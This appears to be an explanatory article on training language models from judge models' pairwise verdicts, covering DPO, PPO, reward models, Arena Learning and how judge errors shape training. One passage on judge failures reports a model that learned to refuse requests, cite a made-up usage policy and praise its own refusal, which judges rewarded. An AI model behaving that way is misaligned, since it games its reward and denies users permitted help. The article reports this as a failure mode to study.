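# Training language models on a judge model's pairwise verdicts, and how the judge's errors limit what they learn

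## How preferences train a language model, and where the judge comes in

A judge model is a language model that reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, or calls a tie. Developers use its verdicts to train other language models, where they once used the choices of paid human annotators. This training is part of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the effect of post-training with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw model names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, senators and stray web text, while a post-trained model of the same size answers in two sentences.

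### Why developers collect comparisons

Most requests to an assistant can't be checked against a right answer or a set of tests, as arithmetic and code can. We have no formula for scoring a letter of condolence, for example, but most people can say which of two letters they would rather send. Lambert says one of the core intuitions behind preference data is that it is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

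The basic unit is the preference pair, made up of a prompt, a chosen (winning) answer and a rejected (losing) one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, so two flawed answers can still make a useful pair. Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer the winner, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before training.

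### From wins to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

Learning from wins and losses requires some link between them and quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

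$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A wins roughly 73 comparisons in 100. With a difference of 3, it would win about 95. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73, because the probability depends only on the difference. Comparisons therefore carry no information about the absolute level of quality. Under this model, B still wins about 27 comparisons in 100, so a single verdict for B is weak evidence that B is better. It also doesn't show whether the annotator made a mistake or tastes differ.

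### Three ways to train on a preference pair

The simplest method discards the losing answer and trains the model on the winning answer $y_w$ with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate given text. Training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer. The verdict only determines which answer the model imitates, so if the judge picks the worse one, the model learns to imitate it.

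A second route keeps the information in the loser. Developers first train a reward model, which gives any single answer a numerical score, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_l$ is the loser. If the reward model already puts the winner ahead by 1, the loss is about 0.31. If it puts the winner behind by 1, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, then writes its own answers and learns to score well on them:

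$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with β as its weight. It measures the average log of how much more probable the policy's answers are under the policy than under the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is common, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left it out by default in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* after seeing no gain from it.

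Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this objective. It samples answers, makes those that earn more than the expected reward more likely, and limits how much a single update can change the model. A separate network usually estimates the expected reward.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt instead of using that network. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, an answer scoring 8 gets +1 and becomes more likely, while an answer scoring 4 gets −1 and becomes less likely.

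Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the total is one. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, averaged over the preference pairs:

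$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The term $g(y_w)$ measures how much more likely the winner has become since training began, and $g(y_l)$ measures the same for the loser. β scales the gap between them, σ converts the result into a predicted chance that the winner wins, and the outer −log turns a low prediction into a high loss. At the start both terms are zero, so the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a gap of 10 between the two terms gives a prediction of 0.73.

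Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight equal to one minus the current predicted probability that the winner is preferred. Pairs where the policy disagrees with the label therefore get the largest updates. This is sensible when the label is right, but when the label is reversed, a policy that has the order right gets the largest updates in the wrong direction.

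In practice, developers combine these methods. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, first fine-tuned a model on the winners, then ran DPO on the full pairs with the fine-tuned model as the reference. Which method is best depends partly on scale and budget. Rafailov's group found DPO at least as good as PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, whereas Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still prevails in current practice, although it takes more engineering.

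### From human labels to model labels

These methods work the same way whoever supplies the labels, and at first people supplied them. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used human choices between short clips of play to train agents on Atari games. Researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard recipe: supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model trained on human comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. ChatGPT followed the same method, which became commonly known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

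In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human preference labels for harmlessness with a model's choices, while keeping human labels for helpfulness. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, showed a model pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and asked which answer better fitted a principle. A reward model trained on both kinds of labels then guided reinforcement learning. Cost was one motive, but crowdworkers had also rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, which taught the earlier assistant to evade. A short list of principles was also easier to inspect and change than tens of thousands of private labels. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. But the method made other changes too, such as having the model criticise and rewrite its own answers,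 so the result did not isolate the effect of replacing human labels with model labels.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google trained one reward model on human preferences and another on the preferences of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They used each to train a smaller model, then asked people to rank the answers. On summarisation, raters preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the supervised baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the model trained on human feedback. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two models directly, neither had a significant lead on either task. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on AI feedback, against 76% from the model trained on human feedback.

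Some of the gain over the baseline came from length, because both trained models wrote longer summaries. After a statistical correction for this, the 71% and 73% fell to 59% and 61%, so the two sources of labels were still nearly tied. People did the final ranking, so the result does not depend on one model's rating of another.

Two other papers supported the switch. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven models and training methods, once with simulated annotators throughout and once with real people. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 for only the models the team had trained itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Such agreement is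 only one of several measures of a judge's accuracy.

### What a judge saves

Published estimates of the cost of one labelled comparison vary widely, but in all of them a judge model is at least ten times cheaper than a human annotator.

| Estimate | Human label (US dollars) | Judge's label (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | about 0.30 | 0.006 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.06 |
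| Lambert | 1 or more, sometimes above 10 | under 0.01 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 1.30 | 0.010 to 0.019 |

The rows do not cover quite the same things. The 0.06 figure covers two GPT-4 calls per pair, one for each order of the answers. The judge figure in the last row covers writing the prompts and answers as well as 32 verdicts per pair.

At the prices in that last row, 1,000 dollars buys 769 human-labelled pairs or more than 50,000 judged ones. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two sources by training three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at matched budgets. At every budget where they tried both, the judged data did at least as well as the human data. However, most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, while results with human data kept improving as spending rose. At 13,000 dollars, the human data beat the judged data's best result on helpfulness for two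 of the three models, but it never caught up on summarisation. The team suspects that further gains from the judged data were limited by its quality, since all of it came from one small generator and one judge.

These results need careful interpretation because another language model scored the final answers, and because the two kinds of data differed in their answers as well as in who labelled them. The early advantage is large enough that I don't expect either point to reverse it.

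Human labels also take time. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with much of the early material likely to go to waste. Buyers must also book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. The delay matters because the most useful pairs are on-policy, meaning their answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, and the model in training keeps changing while the annotators work. A judge can label each new version's answers as they appear. Pipelines such as Arena Learning, which stages battles between models and trains on the outcomes, depend on verdicts this fast and cheap.

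### Where a judge is still necessary

Some tasks need no judge. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run code against its tests, and reinforcement learning can use the outcome as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that dates from the Tülu 3 project of 2024. DeepSeek's R1 model made it famous soon afterwards. The same checks can produce preference pairs, with a correct answer as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser.

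Advice, summaries and stories can't be checked in the same way. Liu and colleagues note that training on such tasks still relies mainly on a reward model or a judge. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt, make only some aspects of an answer checkable. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Counting is enough to check that the answer names exactly five, but a judge has to decide whether it conveys "a sense of intrigue and mystery".

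### How a judge can fail

As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while model-made data has little noise and more bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formally defines bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer an answer and the probability that the judge does. The source of that difference matters a great deal for training.

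Random errors can leave the favourite unchanged. If a judge reverses one verdict in five at random, answer A's 73 wins in 100 shrink to about 64, still a majority. Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for the judge's own writing. Exploitable weaknesses may never show up in ordinary pairs, because the answers that expose them appear only once a model is trained for high scores. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to refuse requests, cite a usage policy it had made up, and declare its own refusal appropriate. Both the judge used to train it and a much larger judge rewarded this.

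## Simulated battles as a source of training data: the Arena Learning pipeline

Arena Learning uses one judge's verdicts for supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO, and repeats the sequence. Researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University built it in 2024 as an offline imitation of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Such votes make good training data, but collecting a million of them on the website took about a year. The team estimated that sixteen GPUs could run and judge a million simulated battles in nine days.

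*Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the pipeline. *WizardArena*, the same group's version for the NeurIPS conference later that year, has slightly different numbers and some extra experiments. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones used in both papers, but the papers document each step closely enough to show where the improvement came from.

### The prompts, the opponents and the judge

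The model in training, WizardLM-β, began as Mistral-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters. An initial round of fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had made public, produced a weak chatbot that could take part in battles.

The team then gathered prompts from open datasets. They removed toxic conversations, very short instructions, near-duplicates and non-English text, along with the prompts closest in meaning to questions in the benchmarks they planned to use. That left 276,000 prompts, which they split at random into nine parts of about 30,000. Each training stage used a new part for its battles, so the model had not yet trained on those prompts.

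Its opponents were Command R+ from Cohere, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat from Alibaba, and OpenChat-3.5, a small model that also descends from Mistral-7B. The judge, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, read the prompt and both answers, wrote an explanation, and gave each answer a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, it scored each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. The answer with the higher score won, but the pipeline discarded battles where the gap between the scores was small.

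### One prompt through the three stages

The team's running example is the prompt "Write five sentences ending in apple." One model gets all five right. Another gets one right and ends the others in "fruit", "dessert", "away" and "apples". Suppose Command R+ wrote the good answer and WizardLM-β the bad one, and the judge scored them 9 and 5 whichever answer came first. In the real pipeline, a prompt belongs to only one of the nine parts, and so to one stage, but this example can show what each stage would do with it.

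In the supervised stage, WizardLM-β has lost by 4 points, which is more than the first round's minimum gap of 3, so the prompt and Command R+'s answer become a training example and the losing answer is discarded. If WizardLM-β had won, or lost by less than 3 points, the prompt would not have produced a training example. The first round yielded 14,600 examples, and WizardLM-β trained on them together with the original 10,000 conversations.

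The fine-tuned model then enters new battles on new prompts. It might now get three of its five sentences right and still lose to Command R+. This time the pipeline keeps both answers, with Command R+'s as the chosen one and WizardLM-β's as the rejected one, and trains the model on the pair with DPO, so it learns from its own mistake as well as from a good example. The pipeline also runs battles between the opponents, so many pairs contain no answer from WizardLM-β.

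For PPO, a third set of battles produces more pairs, which are used to train a reward model, also built from Mistral-7B. PPO then trains WizardLM-β on the reward model's scores for its new answers. Llama-3-70B does not judge these answers. Its preferences affect their scores only through the reward model, which was trained on about 20,000 pairs in the first round. If the reward model has learned that following the instruction matters, five correct endings will earn a high reward, but if it has learned that longer answers tend to win, five long sentences about orchards may score just as well.

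After PPO, the improved model battles again on three new parts of the prompt collection. The training sets accumulate, so supervised fine-tuning in the third round uses the original conversations plus the lost battles from all three rounds.

### Results over three rounds

Luo and colleagues measured progress mainly by Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that summarises a player's wins and losses. The difference between two ratings gives the expected chance of a win:

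$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

The ratings use the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The team computed them from battles on 2,000 test prompts, with Llama-3-70B again as the judge, and fixed the rating of an older model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, at 1100.

| Test of the 7B model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
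|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 871 | 1214 | 1246 | 1274 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.41 | 7.74 | 7.98 | 8.16 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.2 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (% wins) | 8.2 | 25.1 | 29.9 | 34.2 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 54.4 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 65.7 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 49.2 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 57.1 |

The first round brought 343 of the 403 Elo points gained, which implies winning about 88% of battles against the starting model. The second round added 32 points and the third added 28, which imply winning only about 55% and 54% of battles against the previous round's model. Within the first round, supervised fine-tuning raised the rating from 871 to 1117, DPO raised it to 1187 and PPO to 1214. A larger model, built on Mixtral-8x22B and matched against stronger opponents including GPT-4o, also gained most in the first round, rising from 889 to 1318 and then to 1332 and 1349 in the next two.

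The gains were spread more evenly across rounds on the other tests. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, the first round produced a little over half of the total gain. MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval also depend on a judge model, normally GPT-4.

MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key, so a judge's preferences can't inflate the score. WizardLM-β's rise from 54.4 to 65.7 is therefore good evidence that the model really improved. It is weaker evidence that battles teach new knowledge, because the starting model was poor for its size. Other developers had already reached similar scores from the same base model, Mistral-7B, with OpenChat-3.5 at 65.0 and Starling-LM-7B-Beta at 65.1.

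The NeurIPS version reports the first round's results by training stage. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, supervised fine-tuning raised the score from 25.3 to 43.2. Adding DPO brought it to 45.1, and adding PPO instead brought it to 45.6. On MMLU, supervised fine-tuning added 6.2 points and PPO another 1.7. On these two tests, where answers are either right or wrong, most of the first round's improvement came from imitating the winning responses.

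Preference training made a bigger difference in the battles themselves. Luo and colleagues compared several ways of using the same two parts of the prompt collection. Supervised fine-tuning on both parts gave an Elo of 1124, while using the second part for DPO gave 1198 and using it for PPO gave 1205. DPO gained 74 points on the same prompts by also training on the losing answers, so those answers carried useful information. The difference between DPO and PPO is too small to mean much.

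Progress from round to round was also less smooth than the final scores suggest. In the NeurIPS version, the PPO model of round one reached 1205, but the supervised model of round two scored only 1139 before DPO raised the rating to 1237. The rating fell again in round three, from 1246 to 1201, before DPO raised it to 1268. These drops would be expected if each supervised stage restarts from the base model with more examples, rather than continuing from the previous round's preference-trained model.

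### Fewer lost battles, and harder ones

The supervised fine-tuning examples come from battles that WizardLM-β loses, so the supply shrinks as the model improves. It fell from 14,600 examples in the first round to 11,300 in the second and 7,800 in the third. The team slowed the decline by lowering the minimum gap from 3 points to 1 after the first round. By the end, OpenChat-3.5, which WizardLM-β had overtaken in the first supervised stage, supplied only 700 winning answers, against 4,100 from Command R+.

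The average difficulty rating of the remaining prompts rose from 5.8 in the first round to 7.4 in the third, compared with 4.7 for the unfiltered prompts. Writing and information extraction prompts quickly became less common, while coding, mathematics and reasoning prompts made up a growing share.

Luo and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the model spends its training on what it still does badly. But Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *WarriorCoder* that judges often struggle with complex problems, where assessing an answer can be as difficult as writing one. The lower minimum gap also lets in closer verdicts. Later rounds therefore rely on the judge where it is most likely to be wrong. Luo and colleagues did not measure the judge's accuracy round by round, so nobody knows how much this contributed to the slowdown.

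Other loops slow down for reasons unrelated to a judge. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model learns to restructure formal mathematical proofs from preference pairs built from its own attempts. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, and performance levelled off or declined in later ones. *ImProver 2* attributes this to saturation, because the model had already learned the common, useful changes and those that remained were narrower or noisier. A program can measure a goal such as proof length, so a loop can evidently level off even when the scoring is exact.

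Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analysed loops in which the supply of data instead grows as the model improves. The model trains on those of its own answers that pass a check, so a better model gets more training data each round, until the improvement saturates. Arena Learning's supervised stage has no such feedback, so to keep it going, a developer needs new opponents that can still beat the model.

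### Minimum gaps and stronger opponents

The team tried minimum gaps from 0 to 5 points. In the first supervised stage, accepting any gap kept about 30,000 examples and gave an Elo of 1047. The best minimum, 3 points, halved the data and raised the Elo to 1117. For DPO, the best minimum was 2 points, which left 18,100 pairs and raised the Elo from 1165 to 1187. Performance fell on either side of these values.

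A wide gap could help for at least two reasons. It removes close calls, in which a judge is more likely to pick the wrong winner. It also concentrates training on prompts that WizardLM-β handles especially badly, where it can learn the most from the winning response. The experiment changed both at once, so its results don't show whether the benefit came from more accurate verdicts or more instructive examples.

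The choice of opponents mattered even more, as ratings after the first supervised stage show.

| Opponents | Elo |
|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 924 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1015 |
| Command R+ | 1028 |
| A different one of the three for each third of the prompts | 1046 |
| Command R+ and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, everyone against everyone | 1095 |
| All three, everyone against everyone | 1117 |

With the same judge and prompts, using the strongest single opponent instead of the weakest made a difference of 104 points in the rating. In a further test, adding more opponents raised the rating to 1159. But the number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so Arena Learning settled for three.

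They also replaced all three opponents with stronger ones, namely GPT-4o, an earlier GPT-4 model, and WizardLM-2-8x22B, which the same group had trained with Arena Learning. Against these opponents, the 7B model scored 1164 instead of 1117 after supervised fine-tuning, 1232 instead of 1187 after DPO, and 1266 instead of 1214 after PPO. The advantage was already 47 points after supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. One round against the stronger opponents brought the model within 8 points of its score after three rounds against the weaker ones. For a developer with access to better opponents, using them looks much cheaper than repeating the loop.

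### Imitation or selection?

WizardLM-β improved partly because it trained on responses from better models and partly because the judge selected which responses it trained on. Only the second effect depends on the quality of the verdicts, so it is important to separate the two when assessing how good a judge needs to be.

An experiment on data selection comes closest to doing so. The team trained the starting model on 10,000 examples selected in different ways, without DPO or PPO. In the longer paper, the model trained on the judge's selection reached an Elo of 1108, compared with 1072 for a random selection and 1079 for all 30,000 examples.

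How much of this 36-point lead is due to the judge's selection depends on whose answers each model was trained on. According to the NeurIPS version of the paper, WizardLM-β fought only Command R+, and the judge selected the prompts WizardLM-β lost, paired with Command R+'s answers. Two rival selection methods, INSTAG and IFD, also used Command R+'s answers. INSTAG selects complex instructions by tagging their content, and IFD looks for instructions that a model finds hard to follow. The paper does not specify whose answers the random selection used. If they came from the original datasets, the model trained on that selection had a weaker teacher, and part of its deficit comes from the answers rather than the choice of prompts.

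In that version the starting model had a rating of 875. Random selection raised it to 1012, IFD to 1035, INSTAG to 1038 and the judge to 1049. The judge beat INSTAG by 11 points with the same teacher, and random selection by 37 points, possibly with a better teacher. The judge's choice of prompts therefore accounts for roughly 11 to 37 of the 174 points gained, or 6% to 21%. Most of the rest came from training on 10,000 reasonable answers, however they were selected. Even the 11-point lead is somewhat uncertain, because the published margins of about 5 to 7 points on each rating cover random variation in the test battles but not in training.

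The judge may contribute more when it can choose among several models' answers. Battles with all three opponents gave a rating of 1117, against 1028 with Command R+ alone. The judge can identify prompts where Qwen1.5-72B did better than the generally stronger Command R+. But adding opponents also produced more varied answers and more battles for WizardLM-β to lose. Using a different opponent for each third of the prompts, which adds variety without giving the judge a choice of answers, already raised the rating to 1046. That leaves up to 71 points for the judge's choice and the additional data together. Separating those two effects would have required a version that picked one of the three opponents' answers at random.

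Where the answers came from raises a different doubt for DPO. The NeurIPS version of the paper lists which models wrote the 57,300 chosen and 57,300 rejected answers over the three rounds.

| Author | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 26,100 | 2,900 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 22,000 | 4,400 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 3,200 | 30,900 |
| WizardLM-β | 6,000 | 19,100 |

The two large models wrote 48,100 of the chosen answers and only 7,300 of the rejected ones. Even if each of those 7,300 lost to the other large model, a large model beat a small one in the other 40,800 pairs, or 71% of all pairs. A rule that always preferred the larger model's answer would have given these pairs the same labels. The judge still decided which pairs had a wide enough gap to keep, and it found the cases where a small model won. But a judge could make many mistakes on subtle comparisons and still produce much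 the same training set, because the pipeline contains so few of them. Training a version on labels based only on the models' names would have shown what the verdicts added.

The table also shows that WizardLM-β wrote one of the two answers in at most 25,100 pairs, so in more than half of the pairs both answers came from other models.

### The same judge for training and testing

The team used Llama-3-70B's verdicts both to select the training data and to compute the Elo ratings. If WizardLM-β learned to write in ways that this judge rates highly, its Elo rating would rise whether or not people liked the answers. The test prompts also came from the same pool as the training prompts, although the team removed close matches.

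The first round's gain is too large and too widespread for this to explain it. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, which don't need a judge, also rose. Professional annotators also compared the final 7B model with its opponents on 200 prompts. It won 147 and lost 32 against OpenChat-3.5, with the rest ties, and won 49 and lost 105 against Command R+. The judge's counts on the same prompts were similar, at 141 to 36 and 55 to 106, so both sets of verdicts placed the final model above OpenChat-3.5 and below Command R+.

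They did not compare one round's model with the next, and the doubt is more serious for the later rounds. When the team had GPT-4 judge the same test battles, the rating of WizardLM-70B, an older model from the same group, dropped from 1169 to 1107. This 62-point drop is about as large as WizardLM-β's gain in the second and third rounds together. GPT-4 rated 17 models, but no version of WizardLM-β. If the change of judge shifted every round's rating equally, the measured gains would stay the same. Scores on Arena-Hard and MMLU also kept rising, which suggests that the later gains were at least partly real, but their size in Elo points is much less certain.

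Luo and colleagues did not test how a worse judge would affect the models they trained. All the training data came from Llama-3-70B's verdicts, and they did not train a model on verdicts from a smaller judge or on deliberately reversed ones. They compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 only on how each ranked finished models, and the two largely agreed. They acknowledge that both the rankings and the training data may suffer if the judge fails to imitate human evaluators.

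### Later loops of battle and training

*WarriorCoder*, which shares several authors with Arena Learning, applied the method to programming without a fixed judge. In each battle, two of five open models competed and the other three voted. The competitors also wrote the prompts. Given only the opening of a conversation, up to the point where a user would speak, a model generated a plausible user request. The team kept the clear and difficult requests and used supervised fine-tuning to train the target model on the best answer to each.

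Feng and colleagues combine the three votes with the models' Elo ratings, because a weaker model can win a vote by luck or through the judges' bias. An answer's score is 70% the model's expected chance of winning, based on the Elo ratings so far, and 30% the answer's share of the votes. Suppose model A is rated 100 points above model B, which gives A an expected chance of 0.64. If A loses the vote two to one, it still scores 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.33, or about 0.55, and wins the battle. If it loses all three votes, it scores 0.45 and B wins. Once A's lead passes about 160 points, A wins the battle even if it loses all three votes. This weighting protects against random errors, but it also discards some of the cases a judge is there to find, in which the weaker model wrote the better answer.

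The scores come from running the generated code against tests, so they don't depend on any judge. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the score rose from 47.6% to 80.5%. Learning from one expert was enough to reach 75.4%, or 28 of the 33 points gained. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the score rose from 70.2% to 73.3% with one expert and 76.2% with five. As in Arena Learning, a good teacher accounts for much of the gain, particularly on HumanEval. Feng and colleagues varied the number of experts but not the quality of the votes.

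We can learn more about the judge from a loop that has no stronger teacher. *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts with ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on different material. Two models answer a prompt, the other eight score both answers out of ten, and the winning and losing answers become a preference pair. After 1,000 prompts, all ten models train on the pairs with DPO, and the loop runs eight times. Each model has a reputation that rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and changes more when the result is surprising. A model with a high reputation has more influence as a judge.

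The best of the ten models at the end was better than the best at the start on 11 of 12 test sets and level on the other. The gains were modest on questions with exact answers. Scores rose from 77.8% to 81.3% on GSM8K, and from 19.9% to 21.2% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. On open-ended instructions, scored by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average rose from 5.36 to 7.12 out of 10. Models can thus improve by training on the verdicts of their peers, but without a stronger model to copy, these ten gained far less in mathematics than WizardLM-β did in its first supervised stage. They also started from a much higher level, which left less room for improvement.

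Jiang and colleagues also came closer than Arena Learning to testing a worse judge. When they stopped updating the reputations, so that a poor model's scores kept as much weight as a good one's, the GSM8K result fell from 81.3% to 76.5%, slightly below the best model before any training. The score on open-ended instructions fell from 7.12 to 6.17, still above the score before training. These drops may not be due to worse judging alone, because reputations also affect which models battle each other, and a model's reputation correlated only weakly with its performance across all tasks (0.21 on average).

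Some later systems use the competition more directly. In *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), a judge with only 4 billion parameters compares two chains of reasoning about a chest X-ray report, and its verdicts become scores during training. The judge must pick a winner, and it is given the official correct answer. Its task is much easier than Llama-3-70B's because it doesn't have to work out the answer before deciding which explanation better supports it.

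## How a verdict is produced and how a judge's quality is measured

Arena Learning had its judge score both answers twice, once in each order. Other pipelines have the judge name only the winner, score one answer at a time, or reason at length before giving a verdict. These choices affect how many labels are wrong and whether the errors are systematic.

### What goes into the prompt

Most judges are general-purpose models following a written instruction. *EnGRICH* (2026) reproduces the instruction used for Arena-Hard. The judge first writes its own answer to the user's prompt, then compares the two assistants' answers with it and corrects any mistakes. It considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant, concise and, where it matters, creative, and what important information is missing. It ends with a graded label, such as "Assistant A is significantly better".

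The wording of the criteria determines some verdicts in advance. Under this prompt, asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request counts as more helpful than guessing what they meant, so training on the verdicts would push a model towards asking for clarification.

Reasoning before a verdict helps a judge most when one answer is right and the other is wrong. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs that differ in correctness. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, rose from 65.6% to 84.0%, but it needed a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop. On LLMBar, where the worse answer often looks better, reasoning added less than 2 points for GPT-5.6 and 17 for Qwen3.5-4B.

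A cheaper option is to have a strong model write one reference answer per prompt and let a cheap judge check every candidate against it. Subramanian tried this with decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option without writing any text. References from GPT-5.6 raised the JudgeBench score of a decision model called Jev from 82.3% to 91.4%. Picking the best of sixteen answers this way cost half a cent per prompt, compared with about eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The method needs a final answer to check, so it offers little help with tasks that lack one, such as writing a letter of condolence.

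For open-ended questions, a more elaborate prompt helps some models more than others. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared several prompts on 400 pairs with human labels. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 for step-by-step analysis raised its agreement with people by 7.3 points, and adding a scoring rubric and a second run in the opposite order brought the gain to 11.5 points. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve significantly with any of the methods.

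### Scores or a winner

A judge can pick the better of two answers directly, or it can score each answer and have a program compare the scores. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested both methods on text descriptions of a simulated spacecraft trying to land, using the simulator's reward to determine the correct order. Counting a tie as half right, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ordered 57.1% of pairs correctly by scoring and 65.2% by comparing directly. The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash ordered 55.3% correctly by scoring and 66.0% by comparing directly.

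The stronger model did worse at scoring, in good part because its scores bunched together. It gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and another 274 a 0, so half of the pairs tied. On the pairs its scores did separate, it was right about 61% of the time. Those pairs were likely to be the easier ones, so ties probably don't explain the whole gap. When two outcomes were nearly equal, both methods had accuracy close to chance.

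The absolute figures understate the quality of both judges, because many of their disagreements with the simulator involved craft that were standing still on both legs when time ran out. The simulator gave these craft no landing bonus because their engines were still firing slightly, but the judges' instructions didn't mention that the engines had to be off.

Some judges are more accurate when they assess each answer separately than when they compare the two. Subramanian also had decision models assess each answer separately against a checklist of yes-or-no questions. This raised accuracy on LLMBar by 8 to 17 points over direct comparison for four of the weaker models, while the five strongest gained almost nothing. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tests judges of generated video, the best judge agreed with people on 74% of pairs when comparing, more than any judge achieved by scoring.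 Gemini 3.1's scores were competitive, but it was more than 10 points behind the leaders at comparing.

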